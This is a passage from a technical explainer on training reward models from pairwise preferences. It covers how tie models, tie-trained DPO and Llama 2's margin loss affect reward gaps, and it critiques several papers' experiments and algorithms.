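If annotators compare all three pairs equally often, the Bradley-Terry fit gives gaps of 0.79 and 1.58, which are close enough to the theorem's values. The mismatch grows as the true rewards get further apart. With true rewards of 8, 4 and 0, the neighbouring gaps sum to 7.02, while the theorem requires 7.49. The theorem is therefore safer to read as applying to one pair at a time.

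The results above assume that annotators who would call a tie flip a coin when forced to choose. In the threshold account behind the Rao-Kupper model, these annotators still perceive a faint difference and might follow it. If they all did, the Bradley-Terry model would describe their choices exactly and the estimated gap would not shrink. At a true gap of 2 and ν = 3, 69% of the annotators who would call a tie lean toward the better response. A developer could test whether annotators follow these leanings by collecting ties first and then asking the same annotators to choose. Llama 2's reward model did slightly better than chance on the lowest preference grade, which is weak evidence against pure coin flipping, since no reward model can predict a coin flip. But that grade also includes annotators who did see a small difference.

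Annotators may also break ties by a rule, such as HelpSteer's preference for the shorter response, which distorts the rewards more than coin flips do. If the shorter response is listed first and gets all the ties, its share of wins becomes 1 − P(second wins). In the Rao-Kupper model this equals σ(Δ + log ν), so the rule adds log ν to the gap in the shorter response's favour. At ν = 3, a longer response that is better by less than 1.1 ends up with the lower reward. The developer may want this from a length rule, but an unwritten habit, such as favouring the more confident answer, would have the same effect. Picking the response on the left is less of a problem, because shuffling the positions makes that habit equivalent to a coin flip.

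### The sign in the correction algorithm

Liu and colleagues propose a way to correct the shrinkage in existing forced-choice datasets. The bias is the fitted gap minus the true gap, which is −0.39 in the example with a true gap of 2. They subtract this bias from the gap during training, which widens the gap because the bias is negative. Their algorithm does this by taking the reward model's current gap, solving for the true gap that would have shrunk to it, and putting that wider gap into the logistic loss.

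The printed algorithm adjusts the reward model's gap in the wrong direction, shrinking it even though the coin flips have already shrunk it. Training moves the gap inside the logistic loss toward the log-odds of the votes, here 1.61. Because the algorithm widens the model's gap before computing the loss, the widened gap settles at 1.61 and the model's own gap settles at 1.28.

To recover the true gap, the loss must use the shrunk gap, which the developer computes by applying the theorem's formula to the reward model's gap. This doesn't require solving an equation. When the reward model's gap is 2, the shrunk gap is 1.61, which matches the votes, so the loss no longer pushes the reward model's gap up or down. Subtracting the bias is correct only after ordinary training has finished, to convert a fitted gap of 1.61 back to 2.

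The paper compares its correction to the margin in Llama 2, a number that Meta subtracted from the winner's gap inside the loss. The shrunk-gap version does subtract a margin, 0.39 at a gap of 2, but the printed version is equivalent to a negative margin. The code may have the right sign even if the paper doesn't, although the paper's prose and algorithm agree with each other. Liu and colleagues report higher reward accuracy with their correction, but if the code follows the printed algorithm, that result isn't evidence for the theorem. The theorem also doesn't predict a gain in accuracy, because shrinking the gap doesn't change which response wins.

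### What a tie can mean

Splitting ties evenly, flipping a coin and using either tie model all bring the rewards of tied responses closer together. This is reasonable if a tie means the responses are about equally good, but annotators may call a tie for other reasons.

Tang and colleagues studied three Chatbot Arena datasets with about 160,000 comparisons in total, roughly 30–40% of them draws. They replayed the comparisons in order and predicted each result from the models' current ratings. Skipping the rating update after a draw improved prediction accuracy by a relative 0.5% to 3%, depending on the rating system, even though the predictions still had to cover draws. Skipping the same number of updates at random made almost no difference. The double weight that Chatbot Arena gives to draws can't fully explain the improvement, because the largest gain came with Elo, the chess rating system,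 which counts a draw once.

Draws were also nearly as common between models with very different ratings as between models with similar ones. The prompt mattered more than the rating gap. Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 prompts for difficulty and subjectivity, and found draws about 37% more likely on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. They argue that almost any model can answer an easy question and that objective questions lead both models to the same answer.

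This finding is a good reason not to treat a draw as proof that two models are equally capable, but a much weaker reason to drop ties from reward model training. An arena rating is a single score for a model across all prompts, while a reward is a score for one response to one prompt. If two models both correctly name a country's capital, their responses deserve nearly the same reward, even if one model is better at proofs. The finding does add to the doubts about using one tie parameter for all prompts.

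Some ties reflect indifference. An annotator may notice that only one response uses bullet points but not care. A small reward gap is right for that annotator, but perhaps not for users who do care.

Incomparable responses cause more trouble. Suppose a question about a medicine gets one cautious answer and one detailed answer, and the annotator cannot decide whether caution or detail matters more. If someone fixes a small mistake in the cautious answer, the annotator will prefer it to the old version but may still be unable to rank it against the detailed one. If the original answers had been exactly equal, the annotator would now prefer the corrected one. Training on both ties pulls the rewards of the old and new cautious answers toward that of the detailed answer, and so toward each other, although the new version is plainly better than the old.

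An average reward gap near zero doesn't show whether reward models score two responses about equally or disagree about which is better. In an example from Liu and colleagues, two responses answer a question about the themes of *Oliver Twist*. One lists interpretations, such as Oliver as a victim of a harsh society, and the other discusses homelessness and poverty at length. The average gap across the ten reward models was 0.0, but the standard deviation was 0.36, so some models scored the first response higher and others the second. Liu and colleagues count such pairs as likely ties, even though the models may disagree about them.

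Separate buttons for "equally good" and "can't decide" would let developers train on the first kind of tie and drop the second or send it to an expert.

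## Does training on explicitly tied pairs improve language models?

Chen and colleagues tested both tie models inside DPO, first in a 2024 preprint on translation and summarization and then in a NeurIPS 2025 version that adds mathematical reasoning. They used automatic rules, not annotators, to identify ties.

### Ties built from translation scores and reward gaps

For translation, the multilingual language model BLOOMZ-mt-7b wrote several versions of each sentence (32 according to the preprint, 8 according to Chen and colleagues' conference slides). BLEURT, an automatic metric, scored each version against a reference translation. The best and worst versions formed a clear pair, and the two non-identical versions with the closest scores formed a tied pair, so half of the training pairs were ties. Thirty-two versions give 496 possible pairs, so the closest two scores will usually be very close,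 whereas eight versions give only 28 pairs, so the gap between tied scores will usually be larger.

For summarization they used TL;DR, a dataset in which every pair of summaries has a winner. They trained Pythia-2.8B on all of it with ordinary DPO, computed the reward gap of every pair, and treated the pair with the smallest gap for each prompt as tied. This gave about 14,000 ties, 15% of the data. These ties are less convincing than the translation ones, because a fairly small model may give two summaries similar rewards even when one is better.

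Ordinary DPO has no way to record a tie, so Chen and colleagues gave it each tied translation pair with the higher-scoring translation marked as the winner. They gave the Rao-Kupper and Davidson versions the same pairs marked as ties, with ν set to 3 for Rao-Kupper and 1 for Davidson. They trained each version of DPO at several values of β and plotted task performance against KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's output has moved from that of its reference copy.

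Adding the ties to ordinary DPO lowered performance at nearly every level of KL divergence. The two tie losses avoided this drop and performed about as well as ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs alone, with a smaller KL divergence.

In these experiments, training on ties regularized the model but barely changed its best score. How useful that is depends on what else the language model has to do. A model that translates equally well after changing less in training has probably kept more of its other abilities, but translation scores don't measure that. A small KL divergence is also desirable in this setup because BLEURT was used both to choose the training pairs and to score the results. Some of the improvement may come from learning what BLEURT scores highly rather than from translating better, and a model that has changed less has had less room to do that.

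### Why a named winner does harm

At the start of DPO training, the language model is identical to its reference copy, so every reward gap is zero. At that point, the gradient of the loss with respect to the gap has magnitude 0.50 for a pair with a named winner, however small the winner's advantage, and zero for a pair marked as a tie. If half of the data are ties, ordinary DPO, which requires a winner for every pair, gets half of its early gradient contributions from labels that carry almost no information about quality.

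The training curves fit this account. Chen and colleagues tracked one Chinese-to-English run at β = 0.7 and found that the gaps on tied pairs hardly grew in the direction of the labels. The model could not learn a pattern that predicted the winners. The gaps on clear pairs grew much less than they did without the ties, and the updates stayed large instead of shrinking.

Noise may not be the full explanation, since BLEURT does not choose randomly between near-equal translations. If it slightly favours longer translations, for example, the winners of the tied pairs will tend to be longer, and DPO will amplify that tendency. Under the formula that Chen and colleagues use for the ideal model, a response that wins a share q of its comparisons against another has its relative probability multiplied by (q/(1 − q))^(1/β). This factor is about 7 when q is 0.55 and β is 0.1.

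Replacing BLEURT's labels on the tied pairs with random labels could separate the two explanations. The harm would remain if it came from noise, but would mostly disappear if it came from BLEURT's biases.

### The even split was there all along

Ordinary DPO with named winners is a weak baseline for a tie loss. The natural baseline is ordinary DPO with each tie split evenly, which the preprint doesn't list among its methods. But Davidson's model at ν = 1 is equivalent to an even split on a different reward scale, and β sets that scale in DPO. The Davidson runs with β = 0.1 are therefore equivalent to ordinary DPO with β = 0.05 and evenly split ties, except that the loss is twice as large, a difference that common optimizers such as Adam largely cancel out.

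Chen and colleagues ran an even-split baseline under another name, and it performed about as well as the Rao-Kupper loss. Their experiments are good evidence for labeling tied pairs as ties in training, but they give no reason to prefer a threshold model of perception over counting a tie as half a win for each side.

The equivalence also helps determine whether the smaller KL divergence comes from the ties or just from using a different loss. Without tied pairs, Davidson's loss at ν = 1 is ordinary DPO at half the β, and Chen and colleagues had already varied β for ordinary DPO. Changing β only moves a model along the curve of performance against KL divergence for clear pairs. The Davidson runs performed better than that curve at a given KL divergence, so the ties must be responsible.

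A plausible reason is that the best and worst of several translations differ in many ways, some unrelated to quality, and DPO on clear pairs changes the model in all of these ways. A tied pair that differs in word order but not in score shows that word order need not change.

### Telling wins from ties

Chen and colleagues also checked whether the trained models could tell clear pairs from tied ones in translations they had not trained on. They computed the reward gap of each pair, fed it into the Rao-Kupper or Davidson formulas, and took the most probable outcome as the prediction. The test set held equal numbers of clear and tied pairs. The results for β = 0.1 were:

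| Training | Rao-Kupper rule: overall (clear, tied) | Davidson rule: overall (clear, tied) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO, clear pairs only | 60.1% (87.1%, 33.1%) | 65.3% (84.4%, 46.3%) |
| Ordinary DPO, ties with a named winner | 67.0% (72.0%, 62.1%) | 71.0% (59.1%, 82.8%) |
| The tie loss that matches the rule | 73.1% (74.5%, 71.7%) | 73.8% (79.6%, 67.9%) |

The tie losses come first under both rules, but the comparison favors them. Each rule predicts a tie whenever the gap is smaller than a fixed cut-off, which at these values of ν is 0.85 for Rao-Kupper and 1.39 for Davidson. A model trained with a tie loss learns gaps on the scale that suits its own rule. Ordinary DPO doesn't, so it loses points because its gaps are on the wrong scale, even where it ranks the responses correctly.

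The first two rows show how much the cut-off matters, because each row uses the same trained model in both columns. Moving the cut-off from 0.85 to 1.39 raises the overall accuracy of DPO with named winners from 67.0% to 71.0% without further training. This is within three points of the accuracy with the Davidson loss, and tuning the cut-off for each model might close more of the gap.

The gaps are better evidence for the tie losses. After ordinary DPO on clear pairs, gaps on tied pairs averaged 0.7 with a standard deviation of 13.2. Nearly all of the predicted preferences for these pairs were close to 0% or 100%, but they didn't consistently favor one side. Training with a named winner for each tie reduced the standard deviation to 4.8, and the Rao-Kupper loss reduced it to 1.3. The Rao-Kupper loss didn't simply shrink every gap, because the average gap on clear pairs was slightly larger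 with it (2.9) than with named winners (2.4).

Accuracy falls for every method as β rises, but the tie losses remain the most accurate. At β = 1.0 they reach only 58.5% and 62.7% under their own rules, compared with 50% for labeling every pair as clear.

### Mathematics, and ties between metrics

The conference version claims more than regularization. According to the abstract, Chen and colleagues improved on DPO in both translation and mathematical reasoning.

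The mathematical test uses GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The starting model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, answers 70.9% of the test problems correctly. It generated eight solutions to each training problem, and when all eight were correct, Chen and colleagues picked two at random and labelled them a tie. After one pass over the data, the models trained with ties did better than ordinary DPO. In their slides, Chen and colleagues attribute this to "higher preservation of correctness", meaning that fewer of the model's correct answers became wrong after training.

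This gain in task performance may have little to do with the tie model. If each clear pair consists of a correct solution and a wrong one, a problem whose eight solutions are all correct can't supply any. Ordinary DPO then never trains on these easy problems, while training with ties does. A fair control would include the same problems in ordinary DPO in some other form, for instance by adding a penalty for moving away from the reference copy on them.

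The tie loss also does not protect correct answers directly. It depends only on the gap between the two solutions, so it does not change if two correct solutions both become ten times less likely. It does prevent the model from coming to favour one correct solution over another, for example because that solution resembles the winners in other pairs. This would help if DPO harms performance on the easy problems by making the model favour a style, which is plausible but needs its own test.

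For the new translation test, Chen and colleagues called a pair tied when different metrics ranked its two translations differently. The models trained with ties beat ordinary DPO on all of the metrics, with each method at its best value of β. A tie here means that the metrics disagreed, not that they scored the two translations about equally. Two very different translations can therefore count as tied if one metric scores the first much higher and another scores the second much higher. Training on such ties helps a model avoid qualities that only one metric rewards, which may be why every metric improved. The result is weak evidence about whether training on pairs that annotators call "about equal" would help.

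### Ties labelled by language models

Liu and colleagues took an existing preference dataset without ties and used open-source language models to label which pairs were tied. They report that fine-tuning with the Rao-Kupper model consistently outperformed fine-tuning with the Bradley-Terry model on the relabeled dataset. They claim a gain in task performance, whereas the first experiments by Chen and colleagues found mainly a regularizing effect.

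A language model labelled the ties in this experiment, and a person might have labelled different pairs as ties. Liu and colleagues call the lack of human-labelled ties their paper's main limitation, and attribute it to scarce data and the cost of annotation. Their theorem about shrunken reward gaps also doesn't predict the gain. If better responses come from better ranking, the ties must be helping in a way the theorem doesn't describe.

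### Ties that differ in the wrong features

Training on ties can help by teaching a model what to ignore. *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a post on the forum LessWrong that summarizes an ICML paper, describes the simplest method. Developers collect pairs of equally good responses, pick the winners at random or enter each pair in both directions, and train with the ordinary DPO loss, which in effect splits the preference evenly between the two responses.

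It addresses spurious features, which are properties that correlate with quality in the training data but don't contribute to it. In the post's main experiment, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct recommends one of two hotels. Price, distance to the convention centre, star rating and amenities determine which hotel is better. Street number, building age, lobby size and number of employees have no effect on quality, but their correlation with it in the training data is 0.99.

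Clear pairs alone can't show a reward model which of two correlated features matters. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of a hotel's stars and its street number, and the better hotel in every clear pair is one unit higher on both. If the better hotel wins 88% of the time, the reward gap should be 2, and any two weights that add up to 2 will fit. Training that starts with both weights at zero raises them equally, so each ends at 1. If the better hotel in a test pair has one more star but a street number one lower, the reward gap is 1 − 1 = 0, and the model gives each hotel a 50% chance of winning.

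If we add tied pairs with equal stars and different street numbers, the gap in each pair depends only on the weight of the street number. Each tie therefore pulls that weight toward zero, and the clear pairs raise the weight of the stars to compensate. The weights end at 2 for the stars and 0 for the street number, and the gap in the difficult test becomes 2. More clear pairs of the old kind would not have done this, because the model already satisfied all of them.

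The paper behind the post proves a version of this for models whose reward is linear in a fixed set of features and whose weights change little in training. Under those assumptions, models trained with DPO or RLHF put some weight on spurious features even with unlimited data. Ties reduce that weight as long as some of the tied pairs differ in the spurious feature, and near-ties reduce it almost as much as exact ties. In linear models, the ties cut the spurious weights to a third.

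The hotel experiment tested the trained model with the correlation intact, removed and reversed. It used near-ties with random labels and either a large contrast in the spurious features ("informative") or a small one.

| Training data | Correlation intact | Removed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear pairs only | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With 30% uninformative ties | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With 30% informative ties | 92% | 83% | 87% |

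This is a large gain in robustness, with almost no loss of accuracy on familiar data. The results for uninformative ties are harder to explain. In theory, ties help through their contrast in spurious features, yet ties with little contrast deliver 13 of the 23 points gained in the reversed test, and nearly all of the gain when the correlation is removed. Perhaps a little contrast is enough, or perhaps some of the gain comes from the additional data, since the models with ties also trained on the full set of clear pairs. The post addresses the second possibility with an experiment on a small neural network, whose accuracy in the reversed test stayed near 25% as the number of clear pairs rose from 2,000 to 128,000. With ties as a quarter of the data, it reached about 70% once there were 32,000 pairs. That is good evidence about the small network, but the obvious control for Llama is a run with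 30% more clear pairs.

The hotels are also an easy case for the method, because a correlation of 0.99 leaves almost no clear pairs from which the model can learn that street numbers don't matter. In real preference data, length and confident tone probably correlate much less with quality, so clear pairs alone would correct more of the error and ties would help less.

Random labels did not hurt the hotel model's performance on familiar data, whereas Chen and colleagues saw performance drop when they labeled one option in each tied pair the winner. The hotel data had a smaller share of ties, which may be enough to explain the difference. But its labels were also balanced by design, while Chen and colleagues used BLEURT to pick the winners in the translation data. The post warns against training on slight preferences because of this kind of bias. A judge who has to choose between two nearly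 equal options is likely to rely on superficial features, so the winners will tend to have those features.

Some ties are more informative than others. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) proposes choosing them from a fixed pool, under a limited training budget, by estimating how much each would reduce the model's reliance on spurious features. This makes sense if labelling ties is expensive. But it gives up some of the benefit of ties, because a varied, unselected set can also reduce the weight of features that nobody has thought to measure.

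### A tie is only as good as its judge

Readers objected that the post takes for granted the hard part, which is finding responses that really are equally good. One described a more realistic case, in which the training labels reflect what looks good at a glance and the best available check is careful inspection, which is more accurate but still imperfect. The reply was that ties admittedly can't make a model more accurate than careful inspection, but will reduce its reliance on what looks good at a glance.

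That is true, but it also means that ties from a biased judge pass on the judge's bias. An annotator who treats one unit of confident tone as worth half a unit of accuracy will call a tie when one response is a unit more confident and half a unit less accurate. Training on such ties drives the gap between the two responses' rewards to zero, which happens exactly when the reward model gives confidence half the weight of accuracy, as the annotator does. These ties can still reduce the weight of features that don't sway the annotator, but a developer who wants to remove a particular bias needs ties from people or tests that don't share it. The GSM8K ties don't share the bias toward confident tone, because whether a final answer is correct doesn't depend on how confident the solution sounds.

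### From DPO to separate reward models

These results come mostly from DPO, where the language model and the reward model are the same network. Some of them should carry over to a separately trained reward model, because the loss acts on the reward gap in the same way. An accidental gap between two equally good responses leads reinforcement learning to change the ratio of their probabilities, as in DPO. The ratio stays the same if the reward model has learned to give them equal rewards. The regularization that Chen and colleagues found in DPO should therefore also appear when a language model trains against a separate reward model.

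Robustness may matter even more for a separate reward model. DPO trains on a fixed set of responses, while reinforcement learning keeps producing new ones and moves toward whatever scores highest, including responses that combine the spurious features in ways not seen in the training data. The theorem in the tie-training paper covers both RLHF and DPO, but the hotel experiment used only DPO. According to *Selective Tie Learning*, two other methods from 2025, RRM and a form of counterfactual augmentation against length bias, construct neutral, tie-like comparisons and train on large numbers of them.

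The preservation of correct answers on GSM8K is harder to transfer to a separate reward model, because it concerns forgetting during language model training and a reward model doesn't generate answers. At most, a reward model can score correct solutions equally.

Developers who judge a reward model by its reward accuracy may miss all of this, because accuracy doesn't measure whether equally good responses get equal rewards. The hotel model's accuracy on familiar data was 92% both with and without the informative ties.

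Human-labelled ties would be a harder test of these findings. Chatbot Arena's draws come from real users and have mixed causes, whereas the ties in the experiments above came from a metric, a test or a rule applied to every pair in the same way. However, the study of those draws described earlier used them to rate language models, not to train them. A useful experiment would train three reward models on the same set of human comparisons with a tie option, one with the ties dropped, one with them split evenly and one with them fitted using a learned ν, and then compare the resulting language models at the same KL divergence.

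## What does a margin term do to the loss?

A tie option gives annotators one extra answer, and grades give them several. For Llama 2, Touvron and colleagues brought the grade into the loss by subtracting a margin m from the reward gap:

Loss = −log σ(Δ − m)

Here Δ is the winner's reward minus the loser's, and m depends only on the grade. The aim was to make the reward model score two responses further apart when they differ more. Meta tried two sets of margins:

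| | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better / unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small margins | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Large margins | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Other papers use "margin" loosely. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) defines a "Bradley-Terry loss with margin" in which the numbers 1, 3 and 10 multiply the loss, and *When Distance Distracts* (2025) tests one margin inside the logistic function and another outside it. Multiplying the loss by 10 makes a pair count ten times, while subtracting 10 from the gap makes the loss keep pushing strongly for a wider gap until the gap corresponds to odds of about 22,000 to 1.

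### More pressure, but no ceiling

The gradient has the same form as for a win in the Rao-Kupper model, so a labelled pair pushes its gap Δ up with a force of σ(m − Δ).

| Reward gap Δ | Push with m = 0 | Push with m = 1 | Push with m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.05 |

The margin mostly affects pairs that the reward model already ranks correctly. At a gap of 3, a margin of 3 makes the push about ten times as strong. The margin hardly changes the push on pairs that the model ranks badly wrong, because that push is already close to its maximum of 1. Any gain in reward accuracy must therefore come mostly indirectly, from the network learning something on the clear pairs that also helps it rank others.

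In the network's final linear layer, the gradient is the push multiplied by the difference between the network's internal states for the two responses. *When Distance Distracts* points out that a margin changes the push but not this difference. If the network represents two responses almost identically, this layer gets only a small update from them, even when the annotator marked one "significantly better".

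As with the plain loss, the push never reaches zero or changes sign. A "slightly better" pair with a margin of 1 still gets a push of 0.27 at a gap of 2 and 0.02 at a gap of 5. The loss therefore treats "slightly better" as "better by at least a little", and nothing in it keeps the gap small.

Some other losses do have a stopping point. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) mentions two earlier fixed-margin alternatives to DPO. IPO uses a squared error, which pulls the gap back down if it exceeds the margin. SLiC uses a hinge loss, which stops widening the gap once it reaches the margin.

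Because the margin loss puts no ceiling on the gap between rewards, it can fit chains of strong preferences. If A is significantly better than B, and B is significantly better than C, the gap between A and C must be the sum of the other two. With the large margins this could be 6, although the annotators' scale stops at 3. A loss that pulled every "significantly better" pair toward a gap of exactly 3 could not fit all three pairs.

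### Where the gap settles

Under the plain loss, the gap settles at the log-odds of the votes. A margin moves that point. Suppose that 75% of annotators prefer response A, 25% prefer response B, and all of them give the same grade, so that every vote carries the same margin. The votes for A push the gap up with a total force of 0.75 · σ(m − Δ), and the votes for B push it down with 0.25 · σ(m + Δ). Setting these equal, and writing o for the odds of the votes (here 3), gives the best-fitting gap:

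Δ = log( (o − 1 + √((o − 1)² + 4o·e^(−2m))) / (2e^(−m)) )

Without a margin this is log 3, or 1.10. With m = 1 it is 1.78.

| Share preferring A | Best gap, m = 0 | Best gap, m = 1 | Best gap, m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.37 | 1.55 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 1.78 | 3.70 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 3.10 | 5.08 |

When the vote is evenly split, the gap stays at zero. As the vote becomes more lopsided, the amount the margin adds to the gap approaches m. The gap therefore no longer gives the log-odds of the votes, and someone who read a gap of 1.78 as log-odds would wrongly conclude that 86% of annotators prefer A. Someone who knew the margin could convert the gap back to log-odds, but a new pair has no grade and so no margin to remove.

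Adjusting the penalty β in reinforcement learning cannot fully undo the change either, because the margins stretch some gaps more than others. If a pair with a 55% majority gets the bottom grade and a pair with a 90% majority gets the top one, the second gap is 11 times as wide as the first under the plain loss and 25 times as wide with Meta's large margins.

When the two sides give different grades, the margin loss combines the number of votes with their strength, which the plain loss cannot do. If half of the annotators find A significantly better and the other half find B slightly better, the votes are even and the plain loss gives a gap of zero. With the large margins, the gap settles at (3 − 1)/2 = 1 in favour of A. A developer may want this, for example to give more weight to a minority with a serious objection. But the size of the effect depends on margins the developer picked by hand,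 and annotators who mark everything "significantly better" have more influence than those who rarely use that grade.

A margin also partly corrects the plain loss's tendency to give the widest reward gaps to trivial but obvious differences. In the earlier example, the plain gaps were 4.6 for the superfluous sentence and 1.4 for the serious error. If annotators grade the first difference "slightly better" and the second "significantly better", the large margins raise the gaps to 5.6 and 4.1. The gaps are now much closer in size, but the superfluous sentence still has the wider one, because a margin can't shrink its gap.

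Afsharrad and colleagues object that the margin loss is not based on any model of how annotators assign grades. The Rao-Kupper model has the same loss for wins, but it also has a loss for ties that shrinks the gap between the two responses' scores. Meta's loss has no such term. For two equally good responses and a margin of 3, σ(Δ − m) gives each response a probability of about 0.05 of winning. The other 90% is the probability of a tie, which Meta's annotators had no way to record. One can instead read σ(Δ − m) as the probability that a response wins by at least m. That reading suits the top grade, but a middle grade also has an upper boundary, which the formula leaves out.

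### What Meta measured

Touvron and colleagues trained the helpfulness reward model without a margin, with the small margins and with the large ones. They then measured reward accuracy on Meta's own helpfulness test set:

| | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better / unsure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| Small margins | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
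| Large margins | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

The gains are small, and they are largest for the clearest pairs. The small margins produce most of the gains, and tripling the margins adds only 0.3 points in the top category. In the bottom category, the large margins do slightly worse than no margin, and Touvron and colleagues conclude that a larger margin reduces accuracy on similar responses.

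There is little evidence for that conclusion. Meta held out 1,000 pairs from each of its 14 weekly batches, so the test set had at most about 14,000 pairs. If a quarter of them fell into one category, the accuracy measured for that category would have a standard error of 0.7 to 0.8 points. Comparing two models on the same pairs is more precise, so the gain of 1.6 points in the top category is probably real, but the drop of 0.2 points in the bottom category could easily be chance.

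Lower accuracy on close pairs would still make sense. Both sets of margins give the bottom grade a margin of zero, so the loss function for those pairs is the same in all three runs, but the margins on other pairs reduce their share of the training signal. When all gaps are zero, a "significantly better" pair with a margin of 3 produces almost twice the gradient of a "negligibly better" pair, and the ratio increases as the gaps grow. This shifts training toward whatever separates good responses from bad ones and away from what separates two good ones.

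Touvron and colleagues say that accuracy on clearly different responses matters most for improving the chat model, which would favour larger margins. Their claim is less obvious for their main training method, in which the reward model picks the best of several responses from the same chat model. Those responses are probably more alike than the pairs that annotators compared, which came from two different model variants.

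Touvron and colleagues also plotted the reward scores on the test set and found that the margin pushed them toward the extremes, splitting them into a high group and a low group. Larger margins made the split more pronounced. This is expected because the margin keeps widening gaps that are already wide.

The Llama 2 team saw this as a reason to work on reward calibration, because reinforcement learning algorithms such as PPO can be sensitive to a change in the distribution of rewards. PPO uses the size of the reward. Picking the best of several responses depends only on the order of their rewards, so stretching the scale doesn't change which one is picked. Meta added PPO only for the last round of Llama 2's training.

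In a separate check, three reviewers rated each response from 1 to 7, and the average reward rose with the rating. Touvron and colleagues cite this as evidence that their reward models are well calibrated overall, but the average could rise this way even if the reward scores were too extreme.

Lambert presents the margin as a form of regularization for reward models. Regularization usually restrains a model, as the KL penalty does in reinforcement learning, but Meta's margin encourages larger reward gaps.

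### Why Llama 3 dropped the margin

A year later, Meta removed the margin term for Llama 3 but otherwise kept Llama 2's training objective for the reward model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* attributes the removal to "diminishing improvements after data scaling" but gives no accuracy figures for the comparison.

The margin may matter less with more data because a grade is partly evidence of how many other annotators would agree. That evidence is useful when there are few comparisons, but with many, the network can learn the level of agreement from the votes on similar pairs.

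Two other changes at Meta also made the margin less useful. Llama 3's filter kept only pairs with the top two grades. Under the large margins, these grades would get 3 and 2, so the margin would vary little between pairs and carry little information about preference strength. The pairs of edited and original responses apparently had no grade from which to set a margin.

The removal is therefore good evidence that a large developer with plenty of data can do without a margin, but weaker evidence that grades are no longer useful, because Meta still used them to choose which pairs to train on.

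### Is some margin necessary?

In *Mind the Gap*, Mohri and Zhong (2026) argue on theoretical grounds that a margin is necessary. Training minimizes the logistic loss, but developers care about the ranking error, the share of pairs that the model ranks wrongly. Mohri and Zhong prove that for neural networks, a loss close to the minimum does not guarantee a low ranking error.

The proof uses two responses so similar that no network of the given type can separate their rewards by more than a tiny amount, say 0.01. Suppose this is the only pair in the data and the same response always wins. A reward model that gives every response a reward of zero has a loss of 0.693, and the best possible model has a loss of 0.688. Despite this small difference, the best model ranks the pair correctly while the all-zero model counts as wrong, because the proof treats a zero gap as a preference for the other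 response.

This is a worst case, and it does not show that ordinary preference data cause the problem. Subtracting a margin does not by itself remove the problem. With a margin of 1, the two losses differ by 0.007 instead of 0.005, and no margin can make them differ by more than 0.01. The guarantee returns only if the model can reach the margin, and Mohri and Zhong analyse what is lost when a model has too little capacity to do so.

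They also warn against giving every pair the same margin. A fixed margin requires a wide gap even between responses that mean nearly the same thing, and a model can only produce that gap by exaggerating some irrelevant difference. Their own loss, SA-DPO, makes the margin proportional to the distance in meaning between the responses. They report that it beat both DPO and SimPO, a DPO variant with a fixed margin, on two public preference datasets, with a head-to-head win rate of 58.5%.

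Distance in meaning is a poor measure of difference in quality. Two good poems on the same theme may be far apart in meaning, while two recipes that differ only in one wrong quantity may be very close. An annotator's grade is a better basis for the margin in both cases, and Meta's scheme already sets the margin to zero for near-identical responses if the annotator marks one "negligibly better".

### Margins from the model's own gaps

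Most preference datasets have no grades of preference strength, so several methods estimate a margin from something else. One option is to average the reward gap over an ensemble of reward models, which mainly affects robustness. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (Qin, Feng and Yang, 2024) uses the gaps of the reward model being trained.

They first checked whether graded margins help. They had GPT-4 sort part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset into four grades much like Meta's, then trained a reward model with margins based on those grades. Accuracy rose from 64.3% to 65.6% on the pairs that GPT-4 had graded and from 60.8% to 61.7% on the ordinary test set. These gains are similar in size to Meta's.

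Their main method needs no grades. It computes the average reward gap in each batch of 128 pairs and uses this as the margin for pairs whose own gap is below the average. All other pairs get the plain loss. If the average gap is 1, a pair just below it gets a push of 0.50 and a pair just above it gets 0.27.

Qin and colleagues trained five models on six preference datasets, and their method improved accuracy in all 30 comparisons.

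| Model | Average gain over six datasets | Smallest and largest gain |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 2.1 points | 0.4 to 6.3 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.5 points | 0.0 to 1.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.9 points | 0.4 to 1.7 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 1.1 points | 0.3 to 2.1 |
| Llama-7B | 0.4 points | 0.2 to 0.7 |

Thirty improvements out of thirty are hard to explain by chance, even though many of the gains are too small to mean much individually. The gain is smallest for the largest model, and Qin and colleagues suggest that the benefit may level off as models grow. The largest gain, 6.3 points for the smallest model on HH-RLHF, may reflect a weak baseline more than the margin itself. That model reached only 58.9% with the plain loss, while the next larger one reached 69.4%. It may have learned too little in a single pass, in which case any stronger training signal would have helped.

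This margin uses the same formula as Meta's but has a different effect. Meta's margin increases the push most for pairs that annotators found clearest, whereas the batch-average margin increases it for pairs that the reward model separates least well, including truly equal pairs and mislabelled ones. If a mislabelled pair has a gap of −1 and the batch average is 1, its push rises from 0.73 to 0.88. Qin and colleagues expect margins to reduce the effect of noisy labels, but their loss increases it for these pairs.

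They also used the trained reward models to pick the best of N responses, with N between 2 and 256. The win rates stayed above 50%, but for some models they peaked early, at N = 8 for Pythia-2.8B and N = 64 for Pythia-410M. Increasing N further either didn't help or slightly lowered the win rate.

### Comparing one preference with another

Chittepu and colleagues replace the grade with a second comparison. Given that A beat B and C beat D, a judge says which of the two preferences is stronger. The two pairs can come from different prompts. They do this because annotators use rating scales inconsistently, so that one person's "better" is another's "significantly better", while a comparison needs no scale.

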